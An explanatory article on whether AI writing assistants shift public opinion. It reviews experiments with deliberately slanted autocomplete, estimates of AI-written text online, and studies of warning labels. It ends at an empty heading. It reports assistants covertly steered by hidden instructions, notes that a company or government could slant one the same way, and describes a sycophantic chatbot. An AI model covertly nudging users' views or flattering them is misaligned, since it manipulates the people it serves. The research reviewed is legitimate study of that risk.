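# How AI writing assistants may change public opinion over the long run

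## What would it mean for writing assistants to change public opinion?

An AI writing assistant is software that suggests, drafts or rewrites text that a person then sends under their own name. Most today run on large language models (LLMs). Developers train these programs on enormous collections of text to predict which word comes next, then train them further to follow instructions. Some assistants are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, where people paste in their notes or drafts. Others are built into email programs, word processors and social networks.

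People use AI writing assistants for letters to officials, newspaper columns and political posts as well as office email, and researchers have begun to ask whether this help could shift the opinions of a whole population. Such a shift could happen without anyone intending it. A person who asks an assistant to tidy a letter about rent control usually wants only a better letter. But a few models serve a very large number of writers, and if the small changes those models make favor the same side on rent control, the changes add up instead of cancelling out. The result would be drift, a slow and lasting change in the distribution of opinion that no single event explains.

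### Three forms of help

Inline completion is the lightest form of AI writing assistance. As the writer types, the assistant suggests the next few words or the next sentence, which the writer can accept or ignore. The writer picks the topic and begins each thought, so they still decide most of the opinion they express. The assistant influences them by affecting which argument they see first when they are looking for one.

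Writers hand over more to the model when it drafts from their notes. The writer supplies a position, perhaps with a few reasons, and the model determines the paragraph's emphasis, examples, concessions to the other side and strength of conclusion. If the writer gives only a position, every reason in the text comes from the model.

When an assistant rewrites a finished text, the position and the reasons are already on the page. Only the wording and order are left to change, but wording also affects the opinion a text expresses, since deleting a "perhaps", for example, makes a claim firmer.

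*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these arrangements. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. A model then wrote a paragraph from one of those three inputs, and readers who did not know which paragraph was which rated both on clarity, confidence, tone, political position and other qualities. Across 20 scales from 0 to 100, ratings of the model's paragraph differed from ratings of the writer's by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating, and by 10.2 when it had the bullet points. When it had the full paragraph, the difference was 6.0 points if it was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it. Giving the model a finished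 draft therefore reduced the difference considerably but did not eliminate it, while giving it bullet points helped hardly more than giving it the agreement rating alone.

In every form, the writer can still correct the result. The participants were told to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways.

Outside such set-ups, people mix the forms. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) let 55 people use a model however they liked while writing an essay. Some asked it for ideas, some wrote an opening and had the model finish, some asked for a critique, and some had it write the whole essay. Twelve would not let it generate any of their essay.

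### Opinion as a distribution

Public opinion is made up of many people's opinions, which can change in several ways, though polls often report it as one number. Suppose ten people rate a proposal to charge drivers for entering the city centre, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). The table shows their answers at the start and after four imaginary changes. The mean is the average answer, and the spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer is from the mean.

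| Situation | The ten opinions | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 50 | 24.5 |
| Everyone moves up 8 points | 18, 28, 38, 48, 58, 58, 68, 78, 88, 98 | 58 | 24.5 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 50 | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 50 | 12.2 |
| Two camps form | 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 70, 72, 74, 76, 78 | 50 | 24.2 |
| The camps merge | 42, 44, 46, 48, 50, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 | 50 | 4.9 |

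When everyone moves up 8 points, the mean rises and the spread stays the same. Eight points is not much on this scale, but a group that was evenly divided, with four against, four in favour and two in the middle, now favours the charge by six to four. The tails, meaning the people at the far ends, change even more. The number of people below 15 falls from one to zero, and the number above 85 rises from one to two.

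When everyone moves halfway to 50, disagreement halves but the mean stays the same, so a poll that reported only the average would miss the change. The change in the two-camp row is even harder to spot because the mean and spread nearly match those at the start, even though nobody now holds a view between 30 and 70. If each camp then moves 20 points inwards, the two merge, and the same steps in reverse would separate them again.

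An assistant could cause any of these changes. Its directional bias is the average change it makes to a text's stance, and a bias towards one side moves the mean. Homogenization, a fall in the variety of style, arguments or opinions across many people's texts, can shrink the spread without moving the mean. An assistant that made every writer sound more committed to their own side would move the camps further apart.

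### Expressed, held and perceived opinion

The ten numbers in the table could stand for three kinds of opinion. Expressed opinion is the stance in a person's text. Held opinion is what the person believes. Perceived opinion is what readers think the person believes.

The person at 30 might write to the local paper against the charge. An assistant softens the letter until it reads as if someone at 45 wrote it, and the writer sends it without much thought. Their expressed opinion has changed, but they would still vote as before, and their friends still count them as an opponent. If the same person instead reads a few suggested sentences in favour of the charge, finds them convincing and abandons the letter, their held opinion has changed and nobody else can know. Perceived opinion can also change on its own. A reader who learns that an assistant helped with the letter may doubt that the writer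 means it, although the letter and the writer's belief are unchanged.

Experiments have already found some of these gaps. Abdulhai and colleagues measured expressed opinion in essays on whether money leads to happiness, and found that extensive use of the model was associated with a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral. Participants chose how much to rely on the model, so people without strong views may have used it more. Röttger and colleagues measured perceived opinion, and found that readers judged the same writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they read the assisted paragraph. The writers also seemed more alike, with the spread of perceived confidence falling from 24.1 to 20.5. One study may have found firmer opinions and the other blander ones because the British writers in Röttger's study had given the model a position to defend, while the essay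 writers could let it pick one.

Which of the three kinds of opinion matters depends on how opinion is measured. A secret ballot records the opinions people hold. A legislator who reads letters from constituents, or a journalist who reads social media, sees only the opinions people express and has to guess at the rest.

### Routes of influence

The simplest way assistants could change public opinion is by changing the texts people write, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. If assistants work on a share *s* of the texts in a debate and move the stance of each by *b* points on average, the mean expressed opinion shifts by *s* × *b*. For example, if four letters out of ten are assisted and the directional bias is 5 points, the mean moves by 2 points. Random errors in either direction cancel out, but a bias shared across the texts does not. This calculation assumes that both sides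 use assistants equally. If only supporters of the charge use them, only the supporters' letters shift.

Writing assistants can also change the writer's own views. People who accept a suggested sentence have read an argument and presented it as their own, and their view may shift as a result. Researchers call this latent persuasion because the writer usually does not notice it. It matters in the long run because a changed belief can affect what people say and how they vote when they are not using an assistant.

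An assisted argument may then persuade readers in the same way any other argument would, or readers may infer from many assisted texts what other people think. Someone who sees the same three arguments in every post could reasonably but wrongly infer a consensus.

The last route is through the training of later models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that the public web is the largest source of training text for language models, so earlier models increasingly shape the style and norms of later ones. If assisted texts lean one way, a model trained on them may lean a little further, and so may the texts it then helps write.

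### How much writing already passes through AI

All of these routes depend on how many people use assistants and for what. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to OpenAI figures in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays Bloomberg. OpenAI had reported 900 million weekly users in February. About half of U.S. adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to the survey in Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026).

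Not all of these people use the tools to write. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists writing among the leading uses, along with practical guidance and searching for information. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of older data, reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of all messages but made up 40% of work-related ones, and that editing was more common than drafting from scratch. Röttger and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions of people write with AI. Counts of ChatGPT messages understate how much people write with AI because they leave out the assistants built into other companies' email and office software.

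The share of public text written with AI help is harder to establish, because few writers disclose it. Researchers rely on detectors, programs that infer AI involvement from patterns of wording, but these miss some AI text and flag some human text. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then corrected the counts using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when almost nothing should have been flagged. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the most widely linked sites and reached 27.5% on the least linked, such as those of small businesses and private individuals.

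Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a lower share in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, with signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They counted the raw flags of a single detector, which probably explains part of the gap. Limiting the sample to English does not explain it, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. However, Pew Research Center notes in its account of the method that only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, and those pages are not a random sample.

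The figures are smaller for newspaper opinion pages, which, unlike most web pages, argue about public questions. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found that 9.1% were partly or wholly AI-generated. In the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the share was 4.56% of opinion pieces and 0.71% of news articles. Guest contributors, including politicians and executives, accounted for much of the AI use in opinion pieces, while regular columnists hardly used it. Staff of the company that sells Pangram co-wrote the study, but the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing.

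Figures for parliaments cover written texts but not speeches. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on older parliamentary texts and LLM-written versions of them. Of the British written statements from the first four months of 2026, it flagged 2.1% as whole texts and 15.5% for at least one paragraph. It also flagged at least one paragraph in 2.4% of statements from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so some of the 15.5% are likely false positives. For motions in the Swedish parliament's 2025–26 session, the two shares were 6.5% and 9.4%. None of the texts in either country disclosed the use of an LLM.

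The share of AI-generated text varies most on social media. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, reports that the detector Pangram flagged 13.8% of about a million posts of more than 50 words between April and July 2026. It marked more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated, while 98% of Reddit replies appeared to be human-written. The posts came from people who had installed Pangram's browser extension and agreed to share data, so they reflect what those people read. AI-generated text seems to have been very rare in political discussion at first. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined long Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024 with a deliberately strict threshold, and the monthly share in the politics forum never exceeded 1.28%.

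These shares are values for *s* in the sum above, but *b* remains unknown because detectors measure wording, not stance. If assistants moved every flagged text by a hypothetical 5 points in the same direction, the mean expressed opinion would shift by about a quarter of a point at the 4.56% share that Russell and colleagues found on national opinion pages, and by 1.2 points at the 24% estimated for the web. A large change in public opinion through the text alone would therefore require a much stronger bias or much heavier use, unless effects on writers, readers or later models amplify the initial shift.

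## Does a slanted writing assistant change what its user believes?

The main evidence for latent persuasion, in which an assistant's suggestions change the writer's own view, comes from three experiments with 4,088 participants in total. In each, people wrote a short opinion text, and some had help from an assistant that the researchers secretly set up to favor one side.

### The first demonstration

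*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first of the three studies. Earlier research had found that biased suggestions affect the restaurant and movie reviews people write, but had not settled whether they could change opinions on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society, a topic they chose because most people can discuss it and few have entrenched views. About a third of the participants wrote alone, a third had an assistant that suggested text in favor of social media, and a third had one that suggested text against it.

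The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. Whenever a writer paused, it suggested a continuation of at least two sentences, which appeared letter by letter in grey. Writers could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing. To slant the suggestions, the researchers added a hidden instruction at the start of the model's input. The suggestions still followed the writer's view when the writer argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

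A separate group of 500 people judged whether each sentence in the finished posts argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. People who wrote alone called it bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. The researchers estimated that the favorable assistant made people about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant made them about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, or half a standard deviation.

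Some of this difference came from people who wanted to finish quickly. It was 0.38 among participants who spent less than 160 seconds on their post, but still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write the five sentences the task required. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and only 11.5% came entirely from the model.

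After writing, participants answered a survey that asked whether social media is good for society overall. Of those who had written alone, 35% said it is, compared with 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant. On average, the favorable assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. The opinions expressed in the posts shifted more than twice as much as the opinions participants held, at least as far as a survey can measure those. Judging the assistant's influence from the posts alone would therefore overestimate how much people changed their minds.

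Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Only about a third of those who agreed with the assistant and a fifth of those who disagreed thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

### Writing with suggestions or reading a list

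The people who used an assistant in the 2023 experiment read arguments for one side as they wrote, and those arguments might have persuaded them just as well in a leaflet. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this in a later study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments.

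In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinions on testing and several unrelated topics.

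Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who had written with the slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's side than people who had written alone, a little under an eighth of the scale's range. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than reading the list of arguments, so the information in the arguments cannot account for the whole shift. Timing could still explain part of the difference, because the list group read the arguments before writing, while the autocomplete group kept seeing them until the essay was done.

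About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet Dolan reports that the shift occurred among them too. It seems that reading a suggestion while writing can be enough to influence the writer. These people were not a random group, since they had chosen to reject the suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, writers who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing probably started out further from the assistant's side than the average participant, so comparing them with the control group would understate how far they moved.

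The second experiment covered more contentious subjects. Each of its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took a liberal or conservative position depending on the topic. When one participant began with "In my view", the assistant completed the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier. Those who wrote with the assistant had since shifted towards its position, while the control group had not shifted.

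This earlier survey fixed a weakness of the 2023 design. Jakesch and colleagues had not asked for opinions before the writing task, because people who have just stated a position may feel committed to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought beforehand, and even these recollections differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment still made the comparison between groups fair, but the recollections could not be used to measure reliably how far any one person had moved. Answers recorded weeks earlier can be used for this, and the delay makes people less likely to remember their answers and stick to them.

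Participants in the later study were no better at spotting the slant. Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of those who had AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

### Could something else explain the shift?

People in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Jakesch and colleagues tried to prevent this by not asking the main question directly after the writing task. Only about 14% of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when asked what the study was about. The unrelated questions in the later study also made it harder to tell which answer mattered. If participants were only answering as they thought the researchers wanted, the list group should have shifted at least as much as the autocomplete group, because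 a page of arguments for one side reveals a study's purpose at least as plainly. The list had a weaker effect.

Broader evidence also suggests that demand effects are small in online studies. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected. On average, this made no difference to the results. When they also paid people to give the expected answers, the results changed in some cases but not consistently. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, likewise concludes that the likely impact is limited.

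The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) relays Sood's objection that Mummolo and Peterson found no demand effects because many participants were not paying attention. Sood had studied the quality of survey answers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. People who have just written an essay have probably paid more attention than people who clicked through a survey, so they might be better at guessing what the researchers want. But to please the researchers, they would have to know which way to lean, and most of the essay writers thought the assistant was balanced.

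A wish to be consistent is harder to rule out. Someone who has just written in favor of testing might give a matching survey answer to avoid contradicting themselves, even if they privately have doubts. Unrelated questions do not prevent this, because people remember what they wrote. Looking at people who accepted no suggestions does not help much either, because the assistant may have influenced the words they typed themselves. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found signs of this influence when they reanalyzed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers who saw suggestions about a topic, such as mental health, were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for directly accepted text.

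All three experiments also measured opinion within minutes of the writing task. The earlier survey in the last experiment provides a better baseline, but it doesn't show whether the change lasted. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who worked on both studies, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. The shift would have to last until election day and affect how people vote, and the experiments tested neither.

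### Who took part, and with which assistants

Participants in the 2023 study came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Six in ten leaned liberal and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree. They were randomly assigned to groups, so the sample's makeup cannot explain the differences between groups, but other people might react more or less strongly.

Paying participants may affect the results more than their demographics do. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) points out that paid participants have less reason than ordinary writers to make sure a suggestion expresses what they mean. Experiments with long suggestions may therefore overstate the influence assistants have on people writing to their boss or their member of Congress. The larger effect on fast writers in the 2023 experiment fits this concern.

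Baumler and Daumé also found limits to the influence of suggestions. They asked 414 people to write short stories, some of them with a tool that suggested single words, as a phone keyboard does. For some stories, every suggestion went against a gender stereotype, for example by making a president a woman. In some scenarios, people then wrote more stories that broke the stereotype, but these never outnumbered the stories that followed it. Writers overrode these suggestions much more often than ones that matched the stereotype. The study measured what people wrote, not what they believed, but it suggests that single words have less influence on deep-seated associations than whole sentences have on opinions about social media or testing.

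Another limit is that the experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are all far behind the models people use today. The effect appeared with all three, so it doesn't seem to depend on a quirk of one model. Newer models might persuade writers more effectively, but these experiments cannot show that. The shift was larger in the standardized testing experiment than in the 2023 one, but the topic, the length of the suggestions and the answer scale also differed, so the change of model may not be the reason.

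No independent team appears to have replicated the effect on writers' beliefs. Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman worked on both studies, and *Reactive Writers* uses the data from the first. The effect on texts has some outside support. Baumler and Daumé cite work by Dhillon and colleagues, who found that AI suggestions can influence the opinions people express, especially when the suggestions are a paragraph long.

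Most importantly, the researchers built these assistants to be one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues did so to find out whether such influence was possible at all, and they expect most real products to express less definite opinions. When they gave GPT-3 only a single hidden instruction, it still drifted towards the opinion of any writer who argued strongly. An ordinary assistant has no instruction to resist this drift, so it might reinforce the writer's own opinion more often than it pulls the writer to the other side.

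Research on chatbots also suggests that models persuade less without instructions to take a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares conversations in which a model discussed a political topic naturally with conversations in which it was told to argue for one side. The instructed models changed people's attitudes considerably. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The study tested conversation, not writing assistance, so it does not settle what an uninstructed autocomplete would do.

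The experiments may also underestimate the risk. Participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, whereas people use real assistants for years. Bhat and colleagues add that even a model without an obvious slant suggests some arguments and examples and not others. The 2023 and 2026 experiments show that a deliberately one-sided assistant can change the opinions its users report, and a company or a government could make an assistant one-sided with a few lines of hidden text. We can't infer from the size of the shift in these experiments how much an ordinary assistant changes opinions by accident.

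### Why warnings worked in chats but not in writing

In the second of the 2026 experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the slant before they wrote and debriefed others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their views. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the result surprised the team, because similar warnings have protected people against misinformation.

Six months later, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, reported the opposite result for chatbots. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a model that tried to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models can be inaccurate or unbalanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.4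 points out of 100 toward the model's position. Warnings cut this movement by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which position the model would defend, but this made no significant difference.

The content of a warning does seem to matter in chats. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying it as AI. That label gave people no new information, since at least 98% in every group knew they were talking to a machine. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The study used only topics on which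 earlier chatbots had been fairly persuasive, so the 12.6-point shift is not typical of political topics in general.

The warning to writers may therefore have failed because of its content, which news reports describe differently. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which, like the AI label, gives no information about anyone's aims. Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation. But according to Dolan, the researchers explicitly told participants that the tool was biased, and Naaman's account agrees. Such a warning would be close to the one that worked for Orchinik and Rand, so its content is less likely to explain the failure.

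Williams-Ceci has also wondered whether people need the warning at the moment they see a biased suggestion, but two other experiments give little reason to expect that this would be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less, but were about as convinced as everyone else that they had been in the right. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, since its margin of error allows for a reduction in that conviction of up to a fifth of a standard deviation.

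Röttger and colleagues ran the other experiment, a follow-up with 669 writers. Some of the writers had to acknowledge a notice before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. One version of the notice warned that AI tends to make their political opinion seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. The experiment did not measure what the writers believed, but it is another case in which a specific warning at the right moment did not reliably change what people did.

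Whether a warning works may depend mostly on whether people feel they are facing an opponent. In both studies where warnings worked, the chatbot was arguing for a position, and in Orchinik and Rand's it argued against the participant's view unless that view was near the middle. A warning gives people a reason to argue back in such a conversation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who had read the chatbot's instructions reported arguing against it more in their heads. An autocomplete suggestion continues the writer's own sentence, and a flattering chatbot agrees with its user, so there is less to argue against. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments also differed in their models, topics and warnings, and none of them gave the same warning to people who were chatting and people who were writing.

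## Why would a suggested sentence change a writer's mind?

If writers don't treat a suggestion as an opponent's argument, it must change their views some other way. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had not designed its experiments to find out how, but named three possible explanations from older psychology. People may adjust their views to match what they wrote, infer their views from what they wrote, or find that one side's reasons come to mind more easily. Beyond these three, the suggestions may give writers new information or determine which topics they consider.

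### Explanations based on the text

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel uncomfortable when two things they know about themselves don't fit together. He called this cognitive dissonance. Someone who opposes standardized testing but has just written in favor of it can reduce the discomfort by opposing it less. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) described the amount of dissonance as a function of D / (D + C), where D is everything that clashes with the statement and C is everything that justifies it, such as a payment. A person's opinion should therefore change less when they have a better excuse for making the statement.

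In one experiment, students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, and researchers then paid some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Students paid $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 and −0.45 for those who hadn't told anyone the tasks were fun.

Each group had only 20 students, and a much larger test of the theory had a different result. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Most wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually a tuition increase, and the experimenters reminded half of these writers that they were free to refuse. Support for the policy rose by 1.00 point with the reminder, by 0.97 without it, and by 0.47 among students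 who wrote about something else. Writing for the other side changed opinions, but emphasizing the freedom to refuse, which many dissonance researchers considered essential, made almost no difference. The writers felt more conflicted than the comparison group, but those who felt most conflicted supported the policy least, so the study offers little evidence that discomfort drives the change.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s, holds that people often work out what they think by looking at what they have said and done, much as an outsider would. Unlike dissonance theory, it doesn't involve discomfort. A writer who sees three sentences in praise of social media under their own name may conclude that they like it. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, argued that self-perception explains what happens when people act in a way that is close to their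 existing opinion, and dissonance explains what happens when they act against it.

### Explanations based on the writer's thoughts

Festinger and Carlsmith also discuss a rival idea from Janis and King. Janis and King had found that people who improvised a speech for the other side changed their opinions more than people who heard the speech or read it aloud. They thought the speakers convinced themselves by thinking up arguments. In a later version of this idea, called biased scanning, someone who has to argue for one side temporarily looks for reasons that support it, so those reasons come to mind more easily.

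Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, showed that opinions can change before people write anything. He told students that they would have to write an essay in favor of either a general or a specialized college education. They then judged arguments for both sides and gave their own opinion, but never wrote the essay. In the main experiment, with 50 students, those who expected to argue for specialized education averaged 12.0 on a 20-point scale where higher numbers favored it, and the others averaged 9.4. The students had not written anything that they might want their opinions to match, though they may already have felt committed to their assigned side.

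Biased scanning has also failed a test. *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* (1977) found that higher pay did not make people look harder for the other side's arguments or change their minds more. This counts against the idea that motivation makes people search for arguments, but a slanted assistant supplies one side's reasons whether or not the writer looks for them.

The simplest explanation is that a suggestion may contain a fact or an argument the writer did not know. If this is the whole explanation, the effect should be largest for unfamiliar arguments, and reading a list of the same arguments should change writers' minds about as much as autocomplete does.

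A suggestion can also influence which topics a writer thinks about, not just which side's reasons come to mind, as in biased scanning. Research on the news calls this agenda-setting. The political scientist Bernard Cohen observed that the press is much better at telling people what to think about than what to think. Bhat and colleagues apply this idea to writing assistants. A writer who sees a suggestion about lonely teenagers may go on to judge social media by how it affects them, even if the writer rejects the sentence.

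### What happens during a pause

To learn how writers deal with suggestions, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people from the United States and Britain who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant. The interviewer played back a recording of each session, paused it when a suggestion appeared and asked what the person had been thinking. People may not remember their thoughts accurately even a few minutes later, but the replay tied their accounts to particular moments.

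Writers often pause to work out what to say next. In this study, a pause of a second or two triggered a suggestion, often before the writer had finished the thought. One participant, a trained writer, said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This person started typing faster to keep the suggestions from appearing.

A suggestion changes the writer's question from "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this?", which is easier to answer. In a study by Bhat and colleagues, several participants accepted any sentence that they broadly agreed with or that didn't contradict their argument. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Participants then reworded the suggestions or added examples from their own lives, usually keeping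 the main idea. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. It could happen even when participants disagreed with a suggestion. Two who disliked a suggestion argued against it, and so still wrote about its topic.

Writers with an assistant in the 2023 experiment also seem to have spent much of their time judging its suggestions. According to the session logs, they took an average of about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a session that lasted a little over four minutes. If the people writing alone had received suggestions whenever they paused, the suggestions would have been on screen for only 72 seconds. The assistant therefore seems to have added about 38 seconds of reading and deciding.

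### From the suggestion to the essay

Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in essays written with it. The table shows how strongly seeing suggestions on a topic predicted writing about it, first for the whole essay and then excluding the text writers accepted from the assistant.

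| Estimate | Whole essay | Writer's own words only |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a topic's share of the text for each extra percentage point of suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.4 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

If a topic would otherwise appear in 20% of essays, multiplying its odds by 3.97 would raise that to about half. If the odds were 1.65 times as high, writers would cover it in their own words in about 29% of essays.

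These numbers probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions continued whatever the writer had just typed. Someone who was going to write about loneliness anyway would have received more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between groups avoids this problem because the assistants were assigned at random. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to harms such as addiction and bullying, and those with the favorable one wrote more about benefits such as keeping in touch with friends. But the essays in this comparison include suggested text that writers accepted, so it is still unclear how much the suggestions changed what people typed themselves.

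### Why writers still feel in control

The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could reject, edit or delete any suggestion. One noticed while watching the replay that the text had moved away from a neutral starting position, but didn't mind, because they could always undo the change. Another said they hadn't been influenced, because they had turned down some suggestions.

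Writers control what stays in the text, but not which ideas the assistant offers. They can catch a suggestion that is false or goes too far by comparing it with what they believe. It is much harder for them to notice that a suggestion kept them from thinking of a different argument a few seconds later.

Some writers also checked less as they went on. Several admired the polished sentences, and one took them as a sign that the assistant knew the subject. Two began to press the tab key before they had read the whole suggestion, and one of them stopped reading every suggestion in full after about the fourth sentence. But three participants found the assistant a constant intrusion because its opinions or style did not match theirs, and one of them noticed its slant.

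### Which explanations fit the results

Information can explain at most part of the change in writers' views, because the list had a weaker effect. Most adults have also heard that social media can be addictive, so many of the suggestions in the 2023 experiment were unlikely to be new to participants.

Dissonance may explain some of the shift, but probably only a small part. Writers mostly accepted sentences they agreed with, so they had little to feel uncomfortable about. Dissonance could matter more for subjects such as the death penalty, where more people start out firmly on one side.

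Self-perception fits better, since it applies when people write something close to what they already think. It can also account for the people who accepted no suggestions but still shifted, if the suggestions influenced the sentences they typed themselves. Both self-perception and dissonance have trouble explaining why warnings fail. A writer who knows that the tool is biased has an excuse for what the text says, and so should be less inclined to change their opinion to match it or infer their opinion from it, though a writer who feels in full control may never use that excuse.

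Biased scanning explains these results most easily. People can consider a reason even if they reject the suggested sentence containing it, and learning that the source was slanted doesn't make them forget the reason. Writing also gives them time to develop it with their own examples, which people reading a list have less cause to do. The reasons would also have been fresh in the writers' minds when they answered the survey.

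Agenda-setting explains well what people wrote about. It explains a change in attitude only if people also base their answers on whatever topics they have just been considering. This is plausible, but some participants argued against the suggestions, which shows that a writer can address a suggested topic without adopting the suggested opinion.

### How to tell the explanations apart

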